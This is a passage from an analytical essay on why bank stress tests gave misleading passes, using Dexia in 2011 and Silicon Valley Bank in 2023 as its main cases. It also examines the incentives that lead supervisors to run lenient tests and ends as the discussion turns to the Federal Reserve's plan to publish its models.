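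At the same time, Dexia's protection against interest-rate changes began to drain its cash. Its loans earned fixed rates, while the cost of its short-term borrowing moved with the market. To avoid losing money when rates rose, it used swaps, contracts under which it paid other banks a fixed rate and received a variable one. When long-term rates fall, such a swap loses value for the side paying the fixed rate, which then has to hand over collateral. The fixed-rate loans also gain value, so the bank may be no poorer overall, but that gain brings in no cash and the collateral is due at once.

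In the summer of 2011, frightened investors bought German government bonds, which pushed down the long-term rates on which these swaps depended. By early October, Dexia had posted more than €46 billion in collateral, according to the Cour des comptes. Every further fall of 0.1 percentage points in rates required another €1.2 billion. The EBA's adverse scenario assumed that rates would rise, which would have reduced Dexia's collateral payments below what they would have been with no crisis.

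European leaders made matters worse on 21 July, when they announced that private investors would share the cost of a new Greek rescue but did not specify how much those investors would lose. On 23 August Dexia turned to the ECB's overnight lending facility. Its daily cash needs reached between €15 billion and €20 billion, and it was running out of assets the ECB would accept as collateral. The French and Belgian central banks lent it better securities in exchange for weaker ones, and from late September the agency that manages the French state's cash gave Dexia unsecured overnight loans.

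Moody's announced another review on 3 October, and Dexia's shares fell by more than 15% that day. Mariani told the committee that nearly all the remaining unsecured funding disappeared between 3 and 9 October. Depositors also withdrew more than €4 billion from Dexia's Belgian and Luxembourg banks between 30 September and 7 October, about 5% of the total. The Belgian government then took over the Belgian bank, which protected its depositors but cut the rest of the group off from its main source of funding.

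Dexia lost €11.6 billion in 2011. In its results announcement, Dexia (2012) reported that its auditor planned to approve the accounts but draw attention to doubts about whether the company could stay in business. The company's survival plan depended partly on a decision by the European Commission.

### Whether a capital test could have caught it

Dehaene told the Belgian Chamber of Representatives that Dexia had never had a solvency problem, "as the European stress tests proved", and that its need for cash had brought it down. The stress tests are weak evidence for the first claim, because their reliability was itself in doubt. Dehaene was also defending his own record, but the Cour des comptes, which had no such interest, also judged most of the assets to be of good quality. The loss of €11.6 billion does not refute this, since part of it came from breaking up the group, including €4.0 billion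 from the sale of the Belgian bank.

A tougher assumption about Greece would not have changed Dexia's result. In February 2012 euro-area finance ministers agreed on a 53.5% write-down for private holders of Greek bonds. On Dexia's Greek holdings of about €4 billion, that would be a loss of €2.1 billion, or roughly a quarter of the bank's €7.9 billion surplus. To use up the whole surplus, Dexia would have had to lose a further 38% on all €21 billion of its bonds from the five troubled countries. Because €13 billion of those bonds were Italian, that would have required something close to an Italian default. Critics were right that the EBA treated government debt leniently, but this leniency alone did not produce Dexia's pass.

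Including a loss of funding changes the result greatly. If lenders had renewed none of the €96 billion due within a year and Dexia had sold assets to repay them, an average discount of only 8% on the sales would have used up the surplus. If lenders had renewed half, it would have taken a discount of about 16%. Both figures ignore any reduction in risk-weighted assets.

Whether Dexia would have faced such discounts is uncertain. Mariani put the average loss on its bond sales between October 2008 and June 2011 at only about 1%, but the bank had been selling gradually. In 2008 and 2009 the market value of its lower-rated government bonds was about 15% below face value, and the Cour des comptes thought a bankruptcy could have meant discounts of up to 50% on financial assets. Supervisors could therefore have identified the danger with a capital test, but only if they had first estimated how much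 funding Dexia might lose and then counted the cost of replacing it.

A funding stress test would be fairer and more useful if it assumed the withdrawals that a particular bank had reason to fear, since almost any bank fails if all its short-term lenders leave at once. In Dexia's case these risks were known. Mariani testified that in June 2010 he had presented three main risks to a committee of the board: a worsening American property market, damage to the bank's short-term rating, and the spread of the sovereign debt crisis. The second and third brought Dexia down. Supervisors could have built a scenario from them a year before the EBA's test, so it is hard to blame the misleading pass on bad luck.

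### Market prices and unweighted capital

In 2014 Acharya, Engle and Pierret, in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, compared the official results with a measure based on share prices. It estimates how much capital a bank would need to raise if the stock market fell by 40% in six months:

shortfall = k × debt − (1 − k) × (1 − f) × market value

Here f is the expected fall in the bank's own shares during the slump, and k is the required ratio of capital to total assets, which the economists set at 5.5% for European banks. A bank with debts of 95, a market value of 5 and an expected fall of 60% would have a shortfall of 5.2 − 1.9, or 3.3. The calculation does not use risk weights.

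The two methods ranked banks in nearly opposite orders. For the 2011 test, the rank correlation between the market-based shortfall and the official one was −0.79, so the banks that looked weakest to investors tended to have the largest official surpluses. Much of this reflects size, because large banks tend to have both a large official surplus and a large market-based shortfall. The correlation was −0.53 among smaller banks and insignificant among the 15 largest. When Acharya and colleagues recalculated the official shortfall as 5.5% of total assets minus capital, the correlation rose to 0.68 and was positive in both groups. Some of this agreement comes from the formulas themselves, since both now include 5.5% of each bank's size.

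The banks' later share performance is better evidence. The risk weights in the EBA's test did not predict which banks' shares would be most volatile over the following six months, while the market-based measure of risk did. But the EBA's projected changes in capital predicted the ranking of the banks' share returns better than the market-based estimate did. The economists concluded that the EBA had ranked the banks roughly correctly by stress but underestimated how large that stress would be. Relying on risk weights then led to misleading conclusions about which banks needed capital.

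Dexia's government bonds and loans to local authorities carried low risk weights, so its €449 billion of total assets at the end of the scenario counted as only €146 billion. Even with a pass mark of 9%, the level the EBA adopted later in 2011, the bank would have kept a surplus of €2 billion. A requirement of 5.5% of total assets would have been €24.7 billion. Dexia had €15.2 billion, so its surplus of €7.9 billion under the test's actual pass mark would have become a shortfall of €9.5 billion.

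The simpler measure flagged Dexia, but it also flagged many other banks. Using it raised the combined shortfall of 53 banks from €1.2 billion to €390 billion. The French bank Crédit Agricole was €35.8 billion short, nearly four times as much as Dexia, and it survived, although it lost €6.5 billion in 2012. Under the market-based measure, 51 of the 53 banks were short of capital. A supervisor who trusted either measure would have been right about Dexia, but would also have had to act against most of the European banking system.

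The result also depends on the required ratio. International rules then in preparation set a minimum of 3% of total assets, using the broader Tier 1 measure of capital. Dexia's published figures show €16.6 billion of Tier 1 capital at the end of the scenario, or 3.7% of total assets, so it would have passed. Acharya and colleagues found that Deutsche Bank would have failed. Comparing capital with total assets is a useful check on risk weights, but it doesn't show when a bank's lenders can demand repayment.

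### The official defence

European officials defended the stress tests while Dexia was collapsing. According to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011), a Commission spokesperson argued on 5 October that the situation had worsened since July and that the tests had been completely open about banks' government bonds. Michel Barnier, the commissioner for financial services, had said the day before that the problem was now more one of liquidity than solvency.

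Conditions had worsened since July, when nobody knew how large the Greek write-down would be or how far German interest rates would fall. But a stress test is supposed to show what happens if conditions get worse, and the EBA had warned when it published the results that a deeper sovereign crisis could make funding more expensive and harder to get. Dexia's American lenders had also begun to leave by then, if Mariani's dates are right.

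Barnier's point about liquidity is fair, since the test's stated purpose was to measure capital. He also noted that draft European rules would, from 2015, require banks to hold enough liquid assets to survive a month of stress. But officials had presented the results as evidence of "resilience", which most people would take to include the ability to repay lenders. Governments seem to have taken it that way too. The Cour des comptes found that the 2010 and 2011 tests had made Dexia, the governments and the Commission more confident that the bank could cope if the risk grew.

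The strongest defence of the 2011 stress test is that the EBA published each bank's government bonds in enough detail for outsiders to apply their own losses. Acharya and colleagues called this level of disclosure unprecedented for European banks. Outsiders who distrusted the risk weights could calculate Dexia's shortfall of €9.5 billion from the tables released on 15 July. However, Dexia still passed if they instead applied a 50% loss to its Greek bonds. The National Bank of Belgium listed what Dexia's tables contained, which was the results under both scenarios, credit exposures, and exposures to central and local governments. The list does not mention when Dexia's own debts fell due or how much collateral its swaps might require.

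Andrea Enria, the EBA's chair, conceded more than the Commission did, telling a committee of the European Parliament, "We did not manage to reassure markets on the solidity of European banks." City A.M. reported that he especially blamed the treatment of government debt. According to Agence Europe, he also said that Dexia, like many other banks, kept government bonds in an accounting category that did not require more capital when the bonds lost value, and that regulators would have to deal with this.

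## Rising interest rates missing from US tests before the 2023 failures

The accounting problem Enria described also kept large bond losses out of the capital ratio of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies and their investors. SVB failed on 10 March 2023, and Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed within two months.

SVB had never been through the Federal Reserve's stress test. Its first was due in 2024, so it had no published pass from a supervisor, unlike AIB and Dexia in Europe. The American tests gave assurance about other large banks and, by extension, about the banking system and its main risks. In 2022 and 2023 that assurance was based on recession scenarios in which interest rates stayed low or fell.

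### How a safe bond loses value

A fixed-rate bond loses value when market rates rise, because its interest payments stay the same. Suppose a bank pays 100 for a ten-year government bond that pays 2 a year, and the market rate then rises from 2% to 4%. New bonds pay 4 a year, so buyers will no longer pay 100 for the old one. Its price drops to about 84, at which the interest and the final repayment of 100 give a buyer a 4% annual return. A two-year bond would drop only to about 96. Bankers measure this sensitivity as duration, in years. A bond with a duration of six years loses roughly 6% of its value for each percentage point that rates rise.

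The government will still repay 100, so a bank that keeps the bond for ten years gets all its money back. Until then the loss is unrealised. Whether the bank can wait depends on its depositors. If they accept low interest, the bank still earns a margin, and its cheap deposits offset the loss on the bond. If they withdraw their money, the bank has to sell the bond at 84 or borrow against it at around 4% while it pays only 2%.

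*Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank with $10 billion in cash and $90 billion in bonds that pay 3% forever. It has $90 billion of deposits, which also cost it 3%. When the market rate rises to 4%, the bonds fall in value to $67.5 billion. As long as every depositor stays and accepts 3%, the value of the bank's deposit liability also falls to $67.5 billion, so the owners' stake is still $10 billion.

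If depositors withdraw $40 billion, the bank has to pay them in full, which leaves it with $37.5 billion of assets. The remaining $50 billion of deposits are a burden of $37.5 billion, so the owners have nothing. Any larger withdrawal makes the bank insolvent, even if it sells every bond at a fair price. In the model by Correia and colleagues, a run could ruin a solvent bank only if a hasty closure destroyed some of the value of its loans, whereas here the run destroys the benefit of having cheap deposits.

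### SVB's bonds and its depositors

SVB's assets grew by 271% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, compared with 29% for the banking industry, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of its April 2023 review of the failure. Venture capital investors were investing heavily in start-ups, which deposited the money at SVB. The bank put much of it into mortgage bonds issued by government agencies. These bonds carry little risk of default but often run for ten years or more.

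At the end of 2022, securities made up 55% of SVB's assets, compared with 25% at similar banks. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 41%. Its common equity Tier 1 ratio was 12%, compared with 10%, so SVB looked stronger than its peers on the measure that a capital test relies on.

American banks record the "available-for-sale" bonds in their banking book at market value and the "held-to-maturity" bonds at cost. More than three-quarters of SVB's securities were held-to-maturity, and these had an average duration of 6.2 years. MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) puts the unrealised loss on them at more than $15 billion at the end of 2022, when SVB had $11.8 billion of tangible common equity. The available-for-sale bonds were down another $2.5 billion.

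A bank that sells some of its held-to-maturity bonds generally has to revalue all of them at market prices, so SVB sold available-for-sale bonds instead. On 8 March it announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion of new capital. Depositors took this as a sign of distress and withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. SVB expected to lose over $100 billion more on 10 March, but California's bank regulator closed it that morning. The Federal Reserve estimated that the actual and expected withdrawals together came to roughly 85% of SVB's deposits. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days.

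### Why the test had not reached these banks

A 2018 law, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, raised the general threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion. It let the Federal Reserve decide what to require of banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve chose lighter rules for most of these banks, with a stress test only every other year.

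SVB's average assets passed $100 billion in June 2021, but a transition period and the two-year test cycle delayed its first test until 2024. The Federal Reserve calculated that under the old rules SVB would have taken the test every year from 2020. Congress was only partly responsible for the gap, because the Federal Reserve had designed the new categories and kept a long transition. Charles Schwab also benefited, reaching the threshold in 2019 but not taking its first test until 2022, according to Fortune (2023).

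Signature and First Republic were outside the test for a different reason. The Federal Reserve tests holding companies, and neither bank had one. Signature is not on the Federal Reserve's 2022 list, and none of the three failed banks is among the 23 in its *2023 Stress Test Scenarios* (2023).

Mid-sized banks could also choose to leave unrealised gains and losses on available-for-sale bonds out of their regulatory capital. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* reports that SVB and Signature both did so, and that the option existed before the 2018 law. But the 2019 rules changed which banks could use it. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have lost the option in 2020 because it had more than $10 billion of foreign exposure, though the Federal Reserve adds that SVB might have kept its foreign business smaller to avoid this.

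### Recessions in which rates fall

The Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (February 2022) includes a baseline close to private forecasts and a "severely adverse" scenario, which determines the result. The table compares both with the 2023 adverse scenario and with actual rates on US government debt.

| | Three-month rate | Ten-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 baseline | Rises from about 0% to 1.5% by early 2025 | Rises from 1.5% to 2.5% |
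| 2022 adverse scenario | Stays near 0% | Falls to 0.75%, then returns to 1.5% |
| Actual, end of 2022 | About 4% | Slightly below 4% |
| 2023 adverse scenario | Falls to near 0% by the third quarter of 2023 | Falls by almost 3.25 points by the second quarter |

To fight inflation, the Federal Reserve raised the overnight rate it controls from 0.08% in March 2022 to 4.57% a year later, and government bonds with more than 20 years to run lost about 30% of their value. Some of the gap between the stress test and actual conditions was visible within months. The American Bankers Association pointed out in *2022 Stress Test Results and Emerging Headwinds* (2022) that some financial conditions were already tighter than in the test's adverse scenario, which had mortgage rates peaking at 3.8%.

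The direction of rates follows from how the Federal Reserve builds its scenarios. Its framework starts with unemployment, which usually has to reach at least 10%. When so many people lose their jobs, they spend less, inflation slows and the central bank cuts rates to revive the economy. In the 2022 scenario, inflation fell from 8.25% to about 1.25% within three quarters. The three-month rate reached a low of 0.1% in every test from 2019 to 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications*.

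This is a reasonable account of an ordinary deep recession, and such recessions cause most loan losses. But a scenario with 10% unemployment and falling inflation can't also test what happens if inflation persists and the central bank keeps raising rates. That needs a second scenario, and the Federal Reserve had written such scenarios before. Credit Union Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023) identifies 2013 and 2015 as the two exceptions to a long run of scenarios with falling rates.

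There was a partial exception in 2022 too, when banks with large trading operations faced a separate market shock in which Treasury rates rose. The shock applied to trading positions and a few other assets held at market value, so in the same test a bank could lose money on the bonds it traded and gain on identical bonds it planned to keep.

In the 2023 test, falling interest rates in the adverse scenario reduced banks' existing bond losses. The largest banks, which must count losses on available-for-sale bonds in their capital, began with $98 billion of these losses and ended with $61 billion. The banks' combined capital ratio fell by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 the year before, and the Federal Reserve attributed the smaller decline mostly to the path of interest rates. Lower rates also reduced the banks' projected interest income, which offset some of the benefit. But the result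 still improved because the scenario reversed part of the serious loss that rising rates had just caused.

### Adding higher rates to the test

Under the old rules, SVB would have taken its last test in 2022. That test would have started from its accounts at the end of 2021, before most of the losses had occurred, and applied a scenario in which its bonds gained value. CEPR (2023), a left-leaning Washington think tank, argued that such a test would have missed SVB's weakness. Mises Wire, a free-market outlet, took a similar view, comparing SVB's Tier 1 ratio of 14.9% with the combined ratio of the 33 banks in the 2022 test, which started at 14.1% and fell no lower than 11.4% in the adverse scenario. Earlier testing alone would probably have given SVB a misleading pass.

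Adding higher rates to the scenario would not have been enough either, because most of SVB's bond losses had no effect on its regulatory capital. SVB could leave out losses on available-for-sale bonds, and every bank could leave out losses on held-to-maturity bonds. Rising rates could then have lowered the projected capital ratio mainly through income, and SVB's own models predicted that its income would rise.

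SVB's capital ratio depended heavily on which losses were counted. The bank reported a common equity Tier 1 ratio of 12.1% at the end of 2022. The Federal Reserve calculated that including losses on available-for-sale securities would have lowered it to 10.4%, still a comfortable level. Also subtracting the $15 billion loss on held-to-maturity bonds, with tax relief at the same rate, lowers it to about 0.6%. Without tax relief, SVB's capital would have been almost $4 billion below zero.

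Supervisors would have needed to estimate these losses in advance. Amit Seru, who worked with Jiang on the study of bank fragility, gave a rough calculation in slides published by ABFER, an Asian research network for finance and economics. SVB had about $200 billion of assets with an average duration of 3.8 years, so a rise of 3 percentage points in interest rates would reduce their value by about $22.8 billion. Seru put the duration of the bank's deposits and other debts at only 0.2 years, which offset $1.8 billion of the loss. The net loss of $21 billion would exceed SVB's $15 billion of equity.

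By the same arithmetic, a rise of about 2 points would have used up the equity. The Federal Reserve's baseline for 2022 already included a rise of 1 point in the ten-year rate, and inflation was above 8% when the scenario began. A test with a rise of 2 or 3 points would have been severe but plausible, so bad luck is a weak excuse for leaving it out.

It is harder to decide what to assume about deposits. A duration of 0.2 years means that depositors soon leave or demand market interest. If supervisors had expected SVB's customers to keep their money in accounts paying little or nothing, the deposits would have become much more valuable to the bank as rates rose, and it could have passed. A rising-rate test would therefore have caught SVB only if it had also assumed that depositors might leave or demand higher interest.

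SVB did run its own rising-rate test, which estimated the present value of its assets minus that of its liabilities after rates rose by 1 percentage point. The results exceeded the bank's limits for most of the period from September 2020 to October 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another chapter of the review. In April 2022 the managers responded by assuming that deposits would stay longer, which reduced the measured risk without changing the bonds or the deposits.

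SVB's managers also worried about a recession with falling rates, much like the one in the official scenario. Between March and July 2022 they removed the hedges that protected the bank's income against rising rates, because the same hedges would have reduced its income if rates fell. That decision would have looked prudent under the Federal Reserve's adverse scenario.

### How many depositors have to leave

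Jiang and colleagues estimated how much value the assets of almost all American banks had lost as rates rose. They applied the price changes of traded government and mortgage bonds between early 2022 and early 2023 to the banks' loans and bonds, based on their reported maturities. They estimated that the average bank's assets had lost 10% of their value and that assets across the banking system had lost $2.2 trillion, about as much as the banks' combined capital.

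The estimate covers roughly three-quarters of bank assets and treats the rest as unaffected. It also ignores hedges, though Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that interest-rate swaps protected only about 6% of assets. Maturity is a bigger uncertainty, because many borrowers repay mortgages early. When the economists used prices that account for early repayment, the total loss was smaller but still exceeded $1 trillion, and the banks' relative ranking did not change.

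SVB's losses were large but not exceptional. About 500 banks had larger losses relative to their size, and about a tenth of banks had less capital. SVB was extreme in its reliance on uninsured deposits, which funded 78% of its assets. Only 1% of banks relied more heavily on uninsured funding.

To combine the two dangers, the economists calculated a capital ratio after a share *s* of the uninsured deposits has left:

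capital ratio = [book equity − s × uninsured deposits × (book assets / market value of assets − 1)] / book assets

The term in round brackets is the loss on each dollar the bank has to raise by selling assets. A hypothetical bank has book assets of 100, equity of 8 and uninsured deposits of 78, and its assets would sell for 84. Each dollar of withdrawals costs it about 19 cents of equity. If half the uninsured deposits are withdrawn, the bank loses 7.4 and has 0.6 of equity left. If 60% are withdrawn, it loses 8.9 and has negative equity. Using the banks' actual figures, SVB failed this test at a withdrawal of 50% and First Republic at 70%.

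A stricter use of these results is to check whether a bank could still repay its insured depositors. If half of all uninsured depositors had left, 186 banks with about $300 billion of assets could not have repaid them, and if all had left, 1,619 banks with $4.9 trillion could not have. Very few of these banks had failed by early 2024, but that does not refute the calculation, which estimates what a run could do, not how likely one is. The government also protected uninsured depositors at the failed banks and let other banks borrow against their bonds at face value. Still, a supervisor who used the test as a pass mark would have failed many banks that survived, as would one who had used the unweighted capital measure that flagged Dexia in 2011.

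The Federal Reserve also considered what would have happened if SVB had been subject to the liquidity rules that applied before 2019. Those rules required enough easily sold assets to cover a month of stressed withdrawals. SVB would have been about $8 billion short in December 2022 and $14 billion short in February 2023. It would have passed the weaker version in the new rules, which did not yet apply to it, with a ratio of more than 102%. The old rule would have given an early warning, and SVB might have changed its business in response. An extra $14 billion would have covered only about a tenth of the more than $140 billion that depositors withdrew or were expected to withdraw on 9 and 10 March.

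### The bank's business and its supervisors

One can object that stress testing had little to do with SVB's failure. Hundreds of banks had larger bond losses and did not fail. SVB depended on a single industry, whose companies were using up their cash and whose investors talked to one another. No plausible capital requirement would have let it pay out 85% of its deposits in two days. Signature's failure had even less to do with interest rates. Fortune reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation blamed the bank's exposure to cryptocurrencies and its reliance on uninsured deposits.

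The objection is right about what made SVB unusual, but it treats the run and the bond losses as separate causes. Depositors ran the day after SVB announced a loss on its bonds. If those bonds had still been worth what SVB paid for them, it could have sold them without a loss and would not have had a comparable capital shortfall. The run might have happened anyway if the technology industry had panicked for some other reason, but uninsured depositors would have had much less to fear from withdrawing last.

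A second objection is that supervisors did not need a stress test to know that SVB was badly run. When it failed, SVB had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. Six of them, from November 2021, concerned liquidity management. From July 2022 SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, and supervisors accepted the explanation that the shortfall was "operational". Examiners noted problems with interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding on them until November 2022. They postponed a full examination of the subject to the third quarter of 2023.

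The ratings barely reflected these problems. In August 2022 supervisors lowered their rating of SVB's governance, but they still gave its capital the highest rating and judged its liquidity satisfactory. They then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems, but SVB failed before they delivered it. In mid-February 2023 the Federal Reserve's board received a briefing on rising rates that named SVB as a bank with significant safety risks.

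Given this history, one more warning would probably not have helped. Supervisors might have found it harder to delay acting on a failed stress test, though, because the results feed into a bank's capital requirement by formula, while examiners at SVB had to build agreement before each step. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. The reviewers also found that SVB's satisfactory ratings from its years as a smaller bank made later downgrades harder. Those ratings had given supervisors some false assurance even without a stress-test pass.

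### The scenarios added after 2023

Shortly before SVB failed, the Federal Reserve had begun to look at a second kind of crisis by including an "exploratory" market shock, with a milder recession and higher inflation, in its 2023 scenarios. The shock applied only to the largest American banks, mainly to their trading positions, and had no effect on capital requirements. It would not have tested the bonds that a mid-sized bank planned to keep.

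In 2024 the Federal Reserve added four exploratory elements to its test of 32 banks, again without affecting capital requirements, according to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Federal Reserve Board releases the hypothetical scenarios for its annual stress test* (2024). *The American way*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, presents the new work on higher rates as an attempt to close the gap that SVB's failure exposed, and reports that bankers were divided about it. Unlike a higher capital requirement, an exploratory result does not oblige a weak bank to act.

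Regulators also proposed making more banks deduct unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds from their regulatory capital. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2* notes that this would have reduced SVB's capital by $1.9 billion at the end of 2022. The proposal would still have left out the much larger loss on SVB's held-to-maturity bonds.

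## Why supervisors run lenient tests

Supervisors could have known about many of the weaknesses in these tests, including the mild treatment of Greek bonds and the omission of rising interest rates, so ignorance explains only part of the leniency. Supervisors also had reasons to avoid bad results, and at least one test grew weaker because nobody updated it.

### The risk of announcing a failure

A supervisor that publishes a failing result may start the run it is trying to prevent. Depositors and lenders can withdraw their money within days, while a bank usually needs weeks or months to raise capital. A backstop, meaning money or legal powers ready in advance for a bank that fails the test, reduces this danger because it gives creditors less reason to withdraw.

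Suppose a supervisor knows that a bank is too weak. If it says so, there is a probability r that a run destroys the bank before new capital arrives, at a cost of C. If it passes the bank, there is a probability q that the bank collapses later, which costs C and also damages the supervisor's reputation by K. A supervisor that weighs these costs will announce the failure only if:

r × C < q × (C + K)

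Let C be 100, K be 20 and q be 30%, so that a pass has an expected cost of 36. Without a backstop, r might be 50%, so an announcement costs 50 and the supervisor passes the bank. If a backstop reduces r to 10%, an announcement costs only 10, and the supervisor fails the bank even though it is no weaker than before.

If bad loans pile up during the delay and the later collapse costs 150 instead of 100, the expected cost of a pass rises to 51, slightly more than that of an announcement even without a backstop. But an official who expects to leave office before the collapse may give its cost little weight.

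### Public money in 2009 and in Europe

The first American stress test, in early 2009, had a large backstop. Congress had already created the Troubled Asset Relief Program, a fund for rescuing financial firms, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation was guaranteeing banks' borrowing. Supervisors tested the 19 institutions they considered most important to the financial system against a recession deeper and longer than forecasters expected, with a further steep fall in house prices. They worked out loss rates for each type of loan and reviewed the banks' data and assumptions.

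Supervisors told 10 of the 19 banks to raise a total of $75 billion within six months. Nine of the ten found private money in time. Barr, who was at the Treasury then, credits the public backstop with much of the test's success, and adds that the prospect of spending public money made rigour doubly important.

A government that has to pay for a bank's capital shortfall has a motive to prefer a test that finds a small one. That motive was weaker in the United States in 2009, because Congress had already approved the money. In Europe each state was responsible for its own banks, and some states could barely afford to rescue them. According to the European Court of Auditors' *European banking supervision taking shape* (2014), the European Commission approved €5 trillion of aid to the financial sector between 2008 and 2012, mostly as guarantees and new capital. This was equal to about 40% of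 the EU's annual output. In some countries the aid contributed to the sovereign debt crisis.

A large published shortfall could have damaged confidence in a country's government as well as its banks. The euro area set up a rescue fund in June 2010, but it lent to governments, so a state that used it to save a bank added to its own debt. An enlarged fund, able to lend €440 billion, began operating only in October 2011, after Dexia had collapsed.

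Fewer than one in ten banks failed each of the first two European tests, compared with more than half in the American test. This difference alone is weak evidence that the European tests were more lenient. American supervisors tested their banks near the worst point of the crisis, and the European results included capital that banks had raised, or in 2010 only promised, in response to earlier problems.

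Ireland offers a closer comparison because the same banks took both kinds of test. AIB and Bank of Ireland passed in July 2010, when the Irish state would have had to cover any capital shortfall itself. In March 2011, when a rescue programme was in place, the central bank found both short of capital. This fits the idea that supervisors are more candid when money is available. But the programme's lenders had also demanded a tougher test, and the news about property loans had become much worse.

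### National control of the European tests

The American and European tests differed in more than the money available. American supervisors produced their own loss estimates in 2009, whereas in Europe the banks calculated their results, national supervisors checked them, and the EBA relied on both. CEBS had only an advisory role. The EBA had existed for less than seven months when it published its first results, and the European Court of Auditors found that it had too little legal authority and too few staff for the task. The EBA could not settle disputes between national supervisors or force them to apply the same standards.

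The EBA's main decision-making body, its Board of Supervisors, is made up of representatives of the national supervisors. By law, they must act only in the interest of the Union as a whole. But they remain officials of their national authorities, which can replace them at any time, and no EU body approves their appointment. They also choose the candidate for the EBA's chair, though the European Parliament can object. The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) warns that board members may therefore defend national interests.

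National supervisors also hope for good results because they have usually overseen the tested banks for years, so a failed test reflects badly on their own work. This conflict of interest matters more when they have more freedom in how they check a bank's figures.

The auditors examined the 2018 test and found that this freedom was wide. By then the EBA could demand information directly from banks, order specific reviews and join on-site inspections. It used none of these powers to challenge the national supervisors' checks, and its manual for these checks was not binding. The auditors accept that it still lacked the staff for full oversight.

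Supervisors in Britain, Japan and the United States calculate the effects of the scenario themselves, which gives them more control over the results. The EBA could have asked for this system too. Its board discussed it several times, most recently in December 2016, and a large majority rejected it.

The scenario came from another body with many national members, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the whole financial system. The EBA did not tell it which risks to include or how severe to make them. The resulting economic shock was often milder in countries with weaker economies and more vulnerable financial systems. The EBA's report on the test did not explain that a bank's small loss of capital might reflect a mild shock rather than a healthy bank.

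Some of these differences have a less suspicious explanation. If forecasters expect one economy to grow by 2% and another to shrink by 2%, a scenario in which both shrink by 3% is five points worse than the forecast for the first but only one point worse for the second. A scenario designer could therefore impose the same recession everywhere and still appear to go easy on the weaker country. The auditors found no record of a supervisor asking for a mild shock, and they based their case on how the EBA makes decisions and on the results. They still recommended a minimum level of stress for every country, which would limit the damage whatever the cause.

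The 2018 findings also help separate the effect of a financial backstop from that of national control. By then the ECB supervised the euro area's largest banks, and banks were paying into a common fund for dealing with failures. The backstop was still incomplete but stronger than in 2011. National authorities nevertheless kept much of their influence, and the auditors still found uneven severity. A backstop makes it safer for a national supervisor to report bad news, but does not remove its other reasons to avoid doing so.

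Central control removes one conflict of interest, but it does not ensure that the people in charge choose the right scenario. The Federal Reserve ran its own models and still left rising interest rates out of its main scenarios. National supervisors also know their banks better than a small European agency could.

### What supervisors want banks to expect

Supervisors also use tests to influence how banks behave afterwards. Economists Joel Shapiro and Jing Zeng model this in *Stress Testing and Bank Lending* (2024). The supervisor in their model wants to avoid costly bank failures but also wants banks to lend to households and businesses. Banks are unsure how strict the supervisor is, so they use one test to judge how it will treat them in the next.

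Banks judge how lenient a supervisor will be by how lenient it is now, so a lenient test encourages them to lend more freely and a tough one encourages them to take fewer risks. The model therefore predicts lenient tests when the supervisor is mainly worried about a shortage of credit, and harsh ones when it is mainly worried about reckless lending. The supervisor may even be too lenient or too harsh for its own purposes. Because the supervisor and the banks respond to each other, the same economic conditions can lead to either a cautious banking system or a risky one, depending on what each side expects.

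The Irish case gives some support to both predictions. In July 2010 European governments wanted banks to keep lending through a weak recovery, a situation in which the model predicts leniency. In March 2011 the Irish central bank was deliberately harsh for the sake of its reputation, but it was trying to convince the bond market rather than the banks, so this fits the model only loosely.

A model that predicts both leniency and harshness is hard to refute. Testing it would require knowing beforehand whether a supervisor feared lost lending or bank failures more, and published records seldom show this. More usefully, the model implies that a supervisor may choose a test's severity partly for its effect on the banks, in which case the result is not simply the supervisor's best estimate of the banks' strength.

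### A test that nobody updated

A test can also become lenient without anyone wanting it to. Congress created Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to support the American mortgage market by buying and guaranteeing home loans. Before the 2008 crisis, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, used a stress test to set their capital requirements. Both companies passed, but the government had to take control of them in September 2008.

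Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen studied this test in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015). The regulator had written the mortgage model into its rules, including the numbers that linked a loan's features to its chance of default, and left it unchanged while the rule was in force. The economists found that the fixed model greatly underestimated mortgage losses as the market changed. The test also assumed too small a fall in house prices.

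Suppose a regulator estimates from old loans that 2% of borrowers would default in a slump. Lenders then start offering loans without checking borrowers' incomes, and 6% of these would default. Once the new loans make up half of the total, the overall default rate in a slump would be 4%. A model that doesn't include income checks would still predict 2%, half the true rate, even though the regulator has not relaxed the test.

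Under a fixed rule, companies know what they must do, courts can check whether the regulator has followed its own procedure, and officials cannot quietly ease the test for a favoured company. But every correction requires a formal change to the rule. There is little pressure to make one in good times, because the companies are passing and a tougher model would cost them money.

### The Federal Reserve's decision to publish its models

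In September 2025 Barr cited the failure of this test as a warning against the Federal Reserve's plans for its own stress test. The plans grew out of a dispute with the large banks over the stress capital buffer, the part of each bank's capital requirement that depends on its test result. In December 2024 the banks' trade associations sued, arguing that the Federal Reserve should let the public comment on the models and scenarios behind these requirements. They complained that opaque models had made the requirements volatile (Hintze, 2026).

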